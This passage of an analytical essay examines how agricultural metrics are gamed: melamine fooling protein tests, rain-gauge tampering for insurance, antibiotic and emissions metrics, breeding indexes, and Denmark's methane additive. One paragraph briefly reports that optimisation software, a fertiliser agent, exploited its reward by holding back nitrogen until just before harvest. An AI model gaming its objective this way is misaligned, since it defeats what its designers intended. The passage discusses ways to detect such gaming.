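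The formula came from 22 manufacturers. Infants who drank the worst-affected brand, Sanlu, took in an estimated 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount of melamine. Parents complained to Sanlu as early as December 2007. The company found melamine in its products in June 2008 but didn't tell the local government until August. The provincial government didn't hear until 9 September.

The weakness of the nitrogen tests was already public. Melamine had poisoned pets in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, where hundreds of dogs and cats fell ill after eating food made with contaminated wheat gluten and rice protein. These ingredients sell for more when they test higher for protein. Scientific American's article, published between the American and Chinese cases, warned that any nitrogen-rich chemical could pass the standard tests and reported that pet-food makers had not decided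 whether to change them.

### Tests that are harder to cheat

After 2008, several countries set limits for melamine, most commonly 1 mg per kilogram in infant food and 2.5 mg in other food. These limits apply only to melamine, and *Incidents and Potential Adverse Health Effects of Serious Food Fraud Cases* describes sellers who add urea to milk, which also raises the nitrogen reading and may harm the kidneys.

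Infrared tests measure how the bonds in protein absorb light. According to Scientific American, laboratories already used them to screen more than 90% of the world's wheat. The tests work best when a laboratory tests the same product repeatedly, so they suit a dairy better than an independent laboratory that receives a different food every day. The laboratory also has to calibrate the machine for each chemical it wants to identify, so a new adulterant could get through.

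Measuring amino acids comes closer to measuring what the buyer wants. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder* examines whether the pattern of amino acids can distinguish genuine milk powder from adulterated powder. Melamine and urea add no amino acids, so they can't make up for missing protein in such a test.

Better tests cost more, but a dairy does not need to run them on every load. It could keep the cheap nitrogen test for all deliveries and send one in fifty, chosen at random, for amino acid analysis. If that analysis always detects the fraud, a station that waters down every load has about an 87% chance of getting caught within 100 deliveries.

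### Insurance that pays on a rain gauge

Ordinary crop insurance requires someone to assess how much a farmer has lost, which takes time, and a farmer with full cover has less reason to look after a failing crop. *Index insurance* avoids both problems by paying according to a measurement, such as rainfall, that the farmer is not supposed to be able to influence. The payment doesn't depend on the farm's actual losses, so a farmer can get paid for low rainfall despite having good grass, or get nothing for dead grass because the gauge recorded enough rain.

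Suppose normal rainfall for a season is 100 mm, and a policy with $100,000 of cover pays when the gauge records less than 90 mm:

payment = $100,000 × (90 − recorded rainfall) ÷ 90

If 80 mm falls, the farmer receives about $11,100. If someone covers the gauge while half of that rain falls, it records 40 mm and the payment rises to about $55,600, although the grass has received the same amount of water. If twenty such policies depend on the gauge, covering it raises the total payment by nearly $900,000. Real policies can use more complicated formulas, but the incentive is the same wherever a low reading triggers a payment.

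*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes how two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to exploit a federal insurance programme. One farmer covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached and tipped over the buckets that collect the rain. The other usually laid a disc blade from a plough-like implement over a gauge in Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency, so the tampering also corrupted public weather data.

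Both men pleaded guilty. They agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, and the court ordered another $3.1 million in restitution. One received two months in prison and the other six. A whistleblower had sued them on the government's behalf, and the whistleblower's estate was due to receive about $500,000 of the settlement.

If the restitution roughly equals what the scheme took, the farmers had to pay about twice their gain. Such a scheme would still make money on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 47%. The threat of prison makes it less attractive, but penalties work best when detection is likely.

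Paying claims automatically from one sensor's readings makes tampering harder to detect. No assessor visits the farm to see whether the grass is green during a recorded drought. The gauge stands outdoors, often unattended, and covering it takes no technical skill. Anyone designing the policy could have foreseen this by asking who gains from a low reading and who can reach the gauge.

The natural defence is a second, independent measure. If three gauges in the example record 40, 80 and 82 mm, their average is 67 mm and the fraud still more than doubles the payment. Using the median, 80 mm, would remove the gain. However, the Colorado group tampered with several gauges, so at least one check should come from a different kind of instrument, such as weather radar or a satellite. An insurer could use that instrument's data to flag suspicious readings and send an inspector before paying.

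### Fewer milligrams, stronger drugs

Antibiotic use on farms helps resistant bacteria spread, including to people. Many countries track this use in milligrams of active ingredient per kilogram of livestock, using standard weights for the animals. *Antimicrobial use in pig herds in Ireland*, for example, counts each breeding sow as 240 kg and each finished pig as 65 kg.

Antibiotics differ in strength, so milligrams are a poor measure of how much treatment animals receive. Suppose one antibiotic requires 20 mg per kilogram of body weight each day and another requires 5 mg. A farm that switches every treatment from the first to the second cuts its total milligrams by 75% while treating just as many animals. This is legal, but it can make resistance more dangerous, because some low-dose drugs, including the fluoroquinolones, are among those doctors most need for serious human infections.

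Figures from British poultry farms appeared to show a switch of this kind. In *Banned in America, soaring use in Britain* (2016), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that members of the British Poultry Council used 1.126 tonnes of fluoroquinolones in 2014, up 59% from 0.71 tonnes in 2013. The council said that total antibiotic use had fallen by 30% over the same period. It didn't comment directly on the rise, so the reason is unclear. The British government's reduction targets date from 2016, so they can't have caused the rise, but the industry had run its own programme to reduce antibiotic use since 2011.

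The Poultry Site's *British Poultry Antibiotic Use Causes Controversy* (2016) reports that fluoroquinolone use fell by 53% in 2015, to below its 2013 level, and that total use fell by another 28%. The Bureau's investigation can't have caused the drop because it came out in February 2016.

### Did German rules cause a switch?

The German news organisation Correctiv argued in *Super bugs* (2016) that new rules to reduce total antimicrobial use had pushed German farms towards potent drugs. Sales data give this only limited support. The table uses figures from *Eight years of sales surveillance of antimicrobials for veterinary use in Germany* (Köper, Bode and colleagues, 2020). Quinolones include fluoroquinolones.

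| | 2011 | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All antibiotics (tonnes) | 1,706 | 1,238 | 805 | 722 |
| Quinolones (tonnes) | 8.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Quinolones as a share of the total | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Quinolone sales rose by half while total antibiotic sales fell by more than a quarter, but nearly all of that rise came before Germany began comparing farms' antibiotic use in the second half of 2014. In the first full year of the new system, quinolone sales fell, though by less than the total. Farms may have changed drugs early because they expected the rules, but the sales figures can't show whether they did.

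A less noticed switch happened among the tetracyclines, an older group of antibiotics. Between 2011 and 2012, sales of tetracycline itself fell from 300 to 226 tonnes, while sales of doxycycline rose from 104 to 192 tonnes. Total sales of the group hardly changed. Doxycycline generally works at a lower dose, so the same tonnage probably treated more animals.

Germany's comparison system avoids this problem because it doesn't weigh the drugs. Flor, Tenhagen and Käsbohrer (2022), in *Contrasting Treatment- and Farm-Level Metrics of Antimicrobial Use*, explain that it counts the animals treated, the days of treatment and the number of active ingredients. In simplified form:

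treatment frequency = (animals treated × days × active ingredients) ÷ animals on the farm

A farm that gives one drug to 200 of its 1,000 pigs for five days scores 1.0, whichever drug it uses. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Sales trends (mg/PCU) of antibiotic VMPs for food-producing animals* (2023), a farm above the median has to review its antibiotic use with a vet. A farm in the top quarter also has to send the authorities a written plan.

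Counting days removes the reward for choosing a stronger drug, but a day on a fluoroquinolone still counts the same as a day on an ordinary penicillin. Germany addressed this with a separate rule. Since March 2018, vets have had to test whether the bacteria are susceptible before using fluoroquinolones or certain cephalosporins, both of which matter for human medicine. That year, quinolone sales fell by 22% and sales of the two restricted groups of cephalosporins by 46% and 55%, while total antibiotic sales fell by only 1.5%. The contrast is good evidence that the testing rule worked.

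The choice of metric may matter less for ranking farms. *Comparison of multiple international metrics for benchmarking antibiotic usage* found that British beef and sheep farms ranked fairly consistently whichever metric was used. The largest differences came from a few products, such as long-acting injections, for which counting treatment days requires a special rule.

### Tracking the most important drugs separately

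Britain still measures antibiotic use in milligrams per kilogram of livestock, but it also tracks the drugs that matter most to human medicine. The Cattle Health and Welfare Group's *recommendations for measuring and comparing the use of antibiotics* (2020) advise dairy farms to calculate both figures. A farm that switches to fluoroquinolones, which are among those drugs, lowers its total but raises the second figure.

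*UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*, a government summary, shows that total antibiotic sales for food-producing animals fell from 36.0 to 15.6 mg per kilogram between 2014 and 2024, while sales of the highest-priority drugs fell faster, from 0.38 to 0.06 mg. FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) reports that total sales rose 2% in 2025, with the highest-priority drugs still below 0.5% of the total. British farms therefore did not meet their targets by switching permanently to these drugs.

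Use may still have shifted towards drugs just outside the priority list. Pig farms cut their total use by 69% between 2015 and 2024, but their use of aminoglycosides rose from 2 to 6.8 mg per kilogram. The share of *E. coli* samples from sick pigs that were resistant to neomycin, an aminoglycoside, rose from 3.9% in 2014 to 14% in 2024. Disease or the loss of other treatments could explain the increased use, so it doesn't prove that farms were responding to the metric. Either way, resistance can worsen while the scores for total use and priority drugs improve.

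Even an accurate count of doses is only a proxy for resistance. In healthy pigs and poultry, the share of *E. coli* samples resistant to at least three classes of antibiotics fell from 57% to 27% over the decade. But in *Campylobacter* from broilers, resistance to ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, rose from 44% to 70%, although poultry farms had almost stopped using fluoroquinolones. Monitoring resistance directly is therefore essential, but resistance levels would be a poor basis for penalising individual farms, because bacteria can stay resistant long after a farm changes its treatments.

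### Fraud, adaptation and exploitation

Fraud makes the recorded figure false. The milk contained less protein than the laboratory reported, and more rain fell than the gauge recorded. Audits and independent instruments are the right defences because they check whether a reading is true. A designer can decide how many checks to pay for by comparing the cost of faking a reading with the money that depends on it.

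When people adapt to a metric lawfully, the reported figure is accurate. If a farm switched to stronger drugs, an auditor who checked every prescription would find that the milligrams used really had fallen. The designer could have foreseen the switch by comparing recommended doses and working out the easiest legal way to improve the score. Using a measure closer to the outcome, such as days of treatment, removes that option, and reporting critical drugs separately makes it less attractive. Punishing farms for the switch would make little sense, since the stronger drug is sometimes the right treatment.

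An optimiser can exploit its objective without falsifying anything or knowing what the objective is for. The fertiliser agent that held back nitrogen until just before harvest achieved high efficiency by its formula. A vet may refuse to prescribe a critical drug if the only reason is to improve a farm's figures, but a program has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. But the designer can run the program thousands of times in a simulator before it is used on a real field. Checking its strategies against a measure left out of its reward, such as the nitrogen remaining in the soil, can reveal the problem early.

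Some cases are hard to classify. The crowding that won the greenhouse contest could have come from people adapting to the rules or from software exploiting its objective. A single scheme can also be gamed in more than one way. Where mortality determines how many broilers a farm may keep, a farmer can adapt to the rule by leaving lame birds alive or commit fraud by omitting deaths from the records, and an audit would catch only the fraud.

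Fraud by a supplier can also mislead a feed mill that uses ration software honestly. Gossner and colleagues cite a batch of rice protein for animal feed that contained 21,000 mg of melamine per kilogram, enough to add almost nine percentage points to its protein reading. Software with a crude protein minimum would favour such a batch because it would appear to be cheap protein, and the mill would unknowingly spend more of its money with the fraudulent supplier.

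## Correcting the objective: weights, limits and replacement targets

A reading can be the wrong thing to maximise even if independent checks have made it accurate. When an objective leaves out something people care about, they can add it with a weight, protect it with a limit, or choose a different target.

### How a change in price can defeat a weight

In *New composite traits for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait*, Ghiasi, Piwczyński and colleagues (2021) estimated that the genetic standard deviation in Polish Holstein cows is about 1,287 kg for milk per lactation and 13.7 days for *days open*, the time from calving to the next pregnancy. The genetic correlation between the two traits is 0.50, so breeding for milk alone makes cows slower to conceive.

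Suppose a breeder counts each extra day open as a loss of €5. The table shows the change per generation as the margin on a kilogram of milk rises. It assumes a selection intensity of 1 and exact knowledge of every animal's genetic merit, so real gains would be smaller. In the columns headed "with limit", the breeder keeps the €5 weight but also requires that days open not increase.

| Margin per kg of milk | Milk, weight only | Days open, weight only | Milk, with limit | Days open, with limit | Cost of the limit per cow |
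|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | +1,089 kg | −0.5 | +1,089 kg | −0.5 | €0 |
| €0.20 | +1,243 kg | +3.6 | +1,114 kg | 0 | €8 |
| €0.30 | +1,269 kg | +4.8 | +1,114 kg | 0 | €22 |

At €0.10, the weight alone protects fertility and the limit costs nothing. At €0.20, the same weight lets days open rise by 3.6 per generation, although the breeder cares as much about fertility as before. The limit prevents this rise but costs €8 per cow, about 3% of the value of that generation's progress. At €0.30, the limit costs about 6% of that value.

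The breeder could instead raise the weight whenever milk becomes more profitable. In this example, fertility holds steady when a day open counts as much as 47 kg of milk, worth €4.70 at the first margin and €14.10 at the third. A weight fixed in kilograms of milk would therefore have kept up with the margin, unlike the one fixed in euros.

A limit gives a system no reason to do better than the limit. In a simulation of the Dutch nitrogen cap, for example, every trained agent applied the full amount allowed. Keeping a weight alongside the limit preserves some incentive to improve. A limit also rules out trade-offs that people might want to make. This objection is fair when the protected trait mainly affects farm income, as fertility does, but weaker when the trait is an animal's chronic pain.

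### Choosing the result and deriving the weights

Geneticists have long had methods that start from the result a breeder wants. In a *restricted index*, the breeder chooses a trait that must not change, then calculates the weights that hold it constant while improving the other traits as much as possible. The 47 kg in the example is one such weight, equal to the genetic correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations (0.50 × 1,287 ÷ 13.7).

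In a *desired-gains index*, the breeder specifies how far each trait should move relative to the others. If d is the list of desired gains and G is the table of genetic variances and covariances, the weights are

b = G⁻¹d

This formula contains no prices. If the breeder wants three fewer days open for every extra 1,000 kg of milk, the formula gives one day open the same weight as 64 kg of milk. Each generation then produces 955 kg more milk than the last and has 2.9 fewer days open.

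The desired gains still imply a relative weight for each trait, even if nobody calculates it. A breeder who asked for a very large improvement in fertility might unknowingly be valuing one fewer day open at several hundred kilograms of milk. Calculating the implied weights is a useful check on whether the request makes sense.

Another approach is to show decision-makers what they can have before anyone chooses a weight. For the Polish cows, the best available combinations per generation include these:

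| Change in days open | Milk gain | Milk given up per day saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| +6.9 | 1,287 kg | – |
| +3 | 1,228 kg | 15 kg |
| 0 | 1,114 kg | 38 kg |
| −3 | 947 kg | 56 kg |
| −6 | 721 kg | 75 kg |

Saving the first few days requires little sacrifice, but the sacrifice grows with each further day. A farmer, a vet and a retailer can discuss which row of the table they prefer without agreeing on the price of a day open. This method works well for two or three traits, but a table covering every combination of the dozen or more traits in a modern dairy index would be too large to read.

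Ghiasi and colleagues propose avoiding weights by selecting on a single composite trait, calculated from milk yield, calving interval, days open and lactation length. They predict that this would add 525 kg of milk and cut 5.2 days open per generation. However, their estimates can't all be right. They put the composite's genetic correlation at 0.87 with milk yield and −0.81 with days open, which requires a correlation of −0.42 or lower between milk yield and days open, but they estimate that correlation at +0.50. The composite also still has weights, which are harder to see because they are built into its formula.

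### What prices leave out

Market prices give welfare too little weight. Shoppers can't see whether a chicken could walk well. People who care about hens benefit when others buy higher-welfare eggs, so they may leave others to pay for them. The animals aren't buyers, so their interests don't directly affect prices. A breeder who bases every weight on farm income, as USDA does in its dairy index, therefore omits the value of welfare that prices miss.

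Economists use *choice experiments* to estimate values that markets miss. They ask people to choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and in some other feature, such as how many birds in a flock are lame. A statistical model then gives each feature a coefficient, which shows how strongly it affects the choice. The value of a feature is

willingness to pay = coefficient on the feature ÷ size of the coefficient on price

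If the coefficients are 0.02 for each percentage-point reduction in lameness and −0.5 for each extra euro per kilogram, people will pay €0.04 more per kilogram for each point of reduction. For a bird that yields 1.5 kg of meat, that is €0.06. A breeder could add this to what lameness costs the farm and use the total as the weight on lameness.

People may promise more in a survey than they would pay in a shop. Olesen, Alfnes and colleagues (2010) reduced this problem by having Norwegian consumers choose between salmon fillets with real money at stake. They were willing to pay roughly 15% more for fish with an organic or welfare label than for similar-looking conventional fish. Surveys of farmers can also inform an index. The Australian dairy industry asked farmers which traits they wanted to improve, and in 2015 it introduced a health-weighted index alongside its main profit index.

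These methods measure how much people value an animal's welfare, which may differ from how much it matters to the animal. If the public cares little about chickens, a survey will give lameness a small weight however much it hurts the birds. This is a reason to back up any weight for severe suffering with a limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) recommends exploring "full value" breeding indexes and a traffic-light system for farmed animals. The indexes would include traits of public or social value as well as economic value, and breeding companies might have to publish them. The traffic-light system would have a red category for animals whose bodies make a good life difficult. Farms would not be allowed to use these animals commercially, and the council suggests that fast-growing broilers might be among them.

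British law contains a limit that looks stricter. Farms may keep animals only if it is reasonable to expect, from the animals' genes or physical traits, that keeping them will have no "detrimental effect on their health or welfare". The rule has little force because it sets no threshold for lameness, mortality or anything else an inspector could measure, and most British broilers are still fast-growing strains. Welfare sensors could help enforce a limit, but they miss some problems, as their critics point out.

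### Emissions per kilogram of product

Some companies and governments have added a target called *emissions intensity*, the greenhouse gases released per kilogram of meat, milk or eggs. It accounts for emissions, which profit leaves out, but it has its own omitted variables.

Part of an animal's emissions comes from keeping it alive, however much it produces. Higher yields spread those emissions over more milk, and faster growth means fewer days of upkeep for each kilogram of meat. Suppose a dairy cow's upkeep causes 4,000 kg of emissions a year, and each kilogram of milk adds 0.5 kg.

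| | Milk per cow | Cows | Emissions per kg of milk | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 kg | 1,000 | 1.00 kg | 8,000 t |
| Higher yield, same total milk | 10,000 kg | 800 | 0.90 kg | 7,200 t |
| Higher yield, same number of cows | 10,000 kg | 1,000 | 0.90 kg | 9,000 t |

Emissions intensity falls by 10% in both higher-yield cases, but total emissions rise by 12.5% if the number of cows stays the same. This could happen if higher yields made milk cheaper and people bought more of it. Intensity is still a useful measure because a country that cuts its own herd and imports the missing milk may only move the emissions elsewhere, possibly to less efficient farms. But a company that reports only intensity doesn't show whether its total emissions are rising.

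Replacing large animals with small ones can also lower emissions per kilogram, as New York University professor Jeff Sebo points out in Sentient's *Breeding Climate-Friendly Livestock May Come at the Expense of Farm Animal Welfare*. But it means farming many more animals. Replacing a 320 kg beef carcass with chickens that each yield 1.6 kg of meat takes 200 birds, and Sentient reports that chickens generally have far worse lives than beef cattle.

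### The Animal Welfare Committee's warning

In its *Opinion on breeding and breeding technologies in commercial livestock agriculture* (2026), the UK Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the government, is concerned that focusing on climate change alone "could adversely skew balanced breeding programmes", because many proposals for cutting emissions favour fast-growing or high-yielding animals. The committee drew on a review of 405 research papers and on evidence from breeding companies, farmers and charities.

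*Balanced breeding* means improving health, fertility, behaviour and production together. The committee says neglected traits don't always worsen gradually, and can reach a tipping point at which many animals suddenly show a problem. It cites a partial success in British dairy herds, where the average time between calvings reached almost 425 days in the mid-2000s and has since fallen to just over 390. The committee credits both better management and breeding decisions that include fertility, as the repaired American index does.

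Many charities told the committee that breeders still care too much about productivity. The committee could not settle this dispute, partly because breeding companies seldom publish their data in scientific journals. Also, much of the evidence it received was about health, and little covered how animals feel or behave.

The committee is particularly worried about breeding cattle and sheep to produce less methane. Microbes in the rumen, the first chamber of the stomach, release hydrogen as they break down plants. Other microbes turn the hydrogen into methane, which keeps hydrogen from building up to dangerous levels. Animals that produce less methane may have different rumens or eating habits, and nobody yet knows how these differences affect their welfare. The committee has called for research, but it has not shown that low-methane animals suffer.

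It also recommends that every definition of sustainability include animal welfare. Its own ethical approach weighs harms to animals against benefits to people, but sets a limit by treating some harms as too severe to inflict under normal circumstances.

Climate and welfare goals are sometimes compatible. The committee notes that healthy, fertile animals that live longer waste fewer resources, so preventing lameness and udder infections can also cut emissions. The goals conflict most over growth rate, an issue that restaurant chains raised in the same year.

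### The restaurants that left the chicken pledge

The Better Chicken Commitment, which began in 2017, asks food companies to use slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space, natural light and enrichment. *18 major hospitality brands step back from Better Chicken Commitment* (Ryan, 2026) reports that eight British hospitality businesses withdrew in February 2026. Between them they had 18 brands, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King. The businesses set up a Sustainable Chicken Forum, which aims to address animal welfare, lower carbon emissions and maintain a reliable supply, among other goals, but does not require slower-growing breeds.

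Nando's said that switching breeds "would almost double the carbon footprint", according to AgNavigator's *Redefining 'sustainable'*. Other estimates are much lower. *"Better Chicken" Is Not Justice For Chickens* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) cites a Wageningen report on the European version of the pledge, which covered six countries. The report found that the carbon footprint per kilogram rises by 6% at the farm and 11% after processing, while farm costs rise by about 19%. A doubling is also hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that a slower-growing bird needs 27% more feed energy.

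The results depend on the breed, the feed and how researchers count emissions from cleared land, so Nando's may have had a particular case in mind. Sentient reports that switching adds about 1 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of chicken and could spare each bird 15 to 100 hours of suffering. For a 2 kg bird, the extra emissions would cost about €0.20 at a carbon price of €100 a tonne, or 0.2 to 1.3 cents per hour of suffering avoided, excluding the higher cost of feed and housing. A company with only a carbon target would count the switch as making things worse, but one that gave even a small weight to the birds' suffering could easily decide that the extra carbon was worth it.

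Welfare groups doubted that carbon was the real reason. Connor Jackson, chief executive of the charity Anima International, said the decision was "about money and nothing else", according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*. Compassion in World Farming's *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens* points out that KFC still supports the European version of the pledge in many other markets. This weakens the carbon argument, because the climate impact of a slower-growing bird doesn't depend much on the country where it is sold. But supply and prices do differ between countries, and the companies listed supply pressures among their reasons.

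The pledge covered more than breed. Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens* says that Nando's had met four of the six requirements and nearly met the one on space. *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, from the charity The Humane League UK, counts 110 remaining commitments that affect Britain. But the withdrawals show that a voluntary limit lasts only as long as companies are willing to pay for it.

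### Denmark's methane additive and the sick cows

From 2025, Denmark required conventional dairy farms with more than 50 cows to reduce methane by changing what the cows ate. Farmers could either feed Bovaer, an additive that blocks methane production in the rumen, for at least 80 days a year, or feed a high-fat diet all year. Earlier trials had found that Bovaer reduced methane and sometimes made cows eat less, but had not found that it made them ill.

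Undark's *In Denmark, Sick Cows and a Lot of Questions* (2026) reports that most farmers waited until about 1 October to start using the additive. Within weeks, many described cows that ate less, gave less milk, had diarrhoea or couldn't stand. Kent Davidsen, who had welcomed the rule, said that ten of his cows died within a month and that the herd recovered soon after he stopped using the additive.

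SEGES Innovation, a Danish agricultural research company, surveyed the affected sector and received 644 replies from about 1,640 farms. Of these, 434 reported lower milk yield and 410 reported digestive or metabolic disorders. Farmers with problems were probably more likely to reply, so the true share with lower yields could be well below the two-thirds in the survey. Even if none of the farms that didn't reply had lower yields, the share would still be about a quarter.

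Kristensen, Kjeldsen and Maigaard (2026), in *Identification of potential adverse effects of Bovaer feeding in practice*, examined records from 73 herds of about 27,650 cows in total. In interviews, 64% of the farmers reported bad effects, but the records showed no overall effect on mortality, udder infections, treatments for digestive disorders, or milk yield adjusted for fat and protein. Estimated annual mortality was 0.17 percentage points higher during Bovaer feeding, with a standard error of 0.35, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 0.9.

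Kristensen and colleagues say that they can't rule out harm, and the records have gaps that could hide it. In 28 of the herds, farmers used less than the full dose, generally because they feared serious side effects. The database did not clearly identify cows that farmers had moved to a sick pen but not treated with prescription medicine. Few farms had weighed leftover feed, although some herds seem to have eaten much less.

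They also suggest why some farmers may have blamed the additive for an ordinary change. Milk volume falls each autumn while fat and protein content rises. Farmers see the drop in volume at once, but laboratory results arrive later. Many farms also switched to new maize silage around the time they started Bovaer. Poor mixing of the additive into the feed seems a less likely explanation. *Dårlig opblanding ser ikke ud til at forklare problemer med Bovaer* (Bang, 2026) reports that SEGES found no statistically significant difference in mixing between herds with and without problems.

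The milk tests may have been misleading. Laboratories estimate protein and other substances with infrared tests, which they calibrate on earlier samples. During Bovaer feeding, the estimates showed more protein and less of a substance that normally rises when a cow uses up body reserves. Kristensen and colleagues expected the opposite because the cows were eating less. They suspect that the calibration included too few samples from cows on Bovaer. A farm relying on these estimates could conclude that its cows were well fed when they were not.

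Bovaer's manufacturer, dsm-firmenich, announced the findings as *Aarhus University confirms Bovaer® works safely on Danish dairy farms* (2026), a title that claims more than the study established. Kristensen was more cautious in Farmers Weekly's *Doubts persist after Bovaer study finds no clear impact*, saying that what some farmers experienced had been "devastating". The evidence makes severe harm across most herds unlikely at the doses farms used, but serious harm in some herds remains possible.

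The rule's timing made the question harder to answer because so many farms started using the additive in the same month. Few similar farms were left for comparison, and the additive's effects are difficult to separate from those of autumn and new silage. The government could have assigned start dates at random through the year and recorded feed intake beforehand. Aarhus University began a project on the additive's effects on cow welfare in 2025, but it runs until 2028.

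Denmark kept the requirement and added exemptions. In November 2025, it temporarily allowed farmers to take affected cows off Bovaer. From October 2026, a farm whose cows showed symptoms the previous year may exempt all or part of its herd, according to B.T.'s *Flere køer kan fremover undtages fra omstridt foderstof* (2026). The exemptions put a welfare limit on the methane target, though farmers must first notice the symptoms and link them to the additive.

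### Why strong rewards draw effort away

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why adding a measurable target can make unmeasured work worse. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, an employer pays a worker to do several tasks and can measure some results better than others. A bonus for the measured task raises effort on it, partly by taking time and attention from the other tasks.

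With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate in their model is

bonus = (B₁ − s · B₂) ÷ (1 + r · σ² · k)

- B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer.
- s is how much unmeasured effort falls for each extra hour of measured effort.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is how noisy the measure is.
- k is how quickly measured effort becomes more burdensome for the worker.

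Suppose an extra hour spent raising the number of weaned piglets is worth €10 but takes half an hour away from checking sick sows. If an hour of checking is worth €12, the net gain is 10 − 0.5 × 12 = €4. If it is worth €20, the net gain is zero and the farm should pay no bonus. The worker's dislike of risk lowers any positive bonus further.

A flat wage works in this model because the worker will do some of both tasks without a bonus. Many stockpeople would look after a sick sow even if no one measured that work. Another solution is to split the tasks between two people, paying one a bonus for output and the other a flat wage for checking the animals.

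The argument also applies to companies. Dan Blaustein-Rejto of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-technology environmental group, told Sentient that companies face much more pressure to make climate commitments than animal welfare commitments. If managers answer for carbon figures every year and rarely for lameness, they will probably put more effort into reducing carbon emissions than lameness, even if they care about both.

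Weakening the reward, as a flat wage does for a worker, doesn't work for optimisation software. Halving every weight in a selection index leaves the ranking of the animals unchanged, so it does nothing to protect an omitted trait. To protect the trait, the breeder has to add it to the index, set a limit or select less intensely.

### Is a better objective enough?

People who favour better objectives can point to corrections that worked in dairy cattle, whose fertility has improved in several countries while milk yield has continued to rise. Reform can also reach very large numbers of animals quickly, because a few companies supply most of the breeding stock for poultry and pigs. Some improvements also pay for themselves. Pol Llonch, an animal scientist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, told Sentient that healthier animals normally turn feed into meat or milk more efficiently, which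 lowers emissions per kilogram.

Critics reply that the same businesses still choose the weights and profit from what the objective omits. Voluntary welfare standards cost money and put companies that keep them at a competitive disadvantage, as the chicken pledge suggests. Peter Stevenson, chief policy adviser at Compassion in World Farming, argues that eating less meat is the only way to cut livestock emissions without badly harming the animals. Sentient cites a 2024 report by the Food System Economics Commission, which found that high-income regions need to cut the animal-sourced food each person eats by 68% between 2020 and 2050, and middle-income regions by 62%.

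HERBIVORE CLUB, an abolitionist newsletter, goes further and argues that reforms mainly make chicken farming socially acceptable. On this view, no set of weights can be right, because using animals at all is wrong. Evidence that a reform helps birds walk better can't refute that moral objection, but the objection doesn't show that birds now on farms would gain from a campaign that rejects the reform.

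Preventing disease can reduce both suffering and emissions, so Stevenson's "only way" is too strong. His argument is more convincing for growth rate, where better welfare usually means more feed per kilogram. If the Wageningen figure of 11% is right, a restaurant chain that switched to slower-growing birds would have to sell about 10% less chicken to keep its total chicken emissions steady. For that chain, limiting both total emissions and suffering would require the smaller industry that Stevenson wants.
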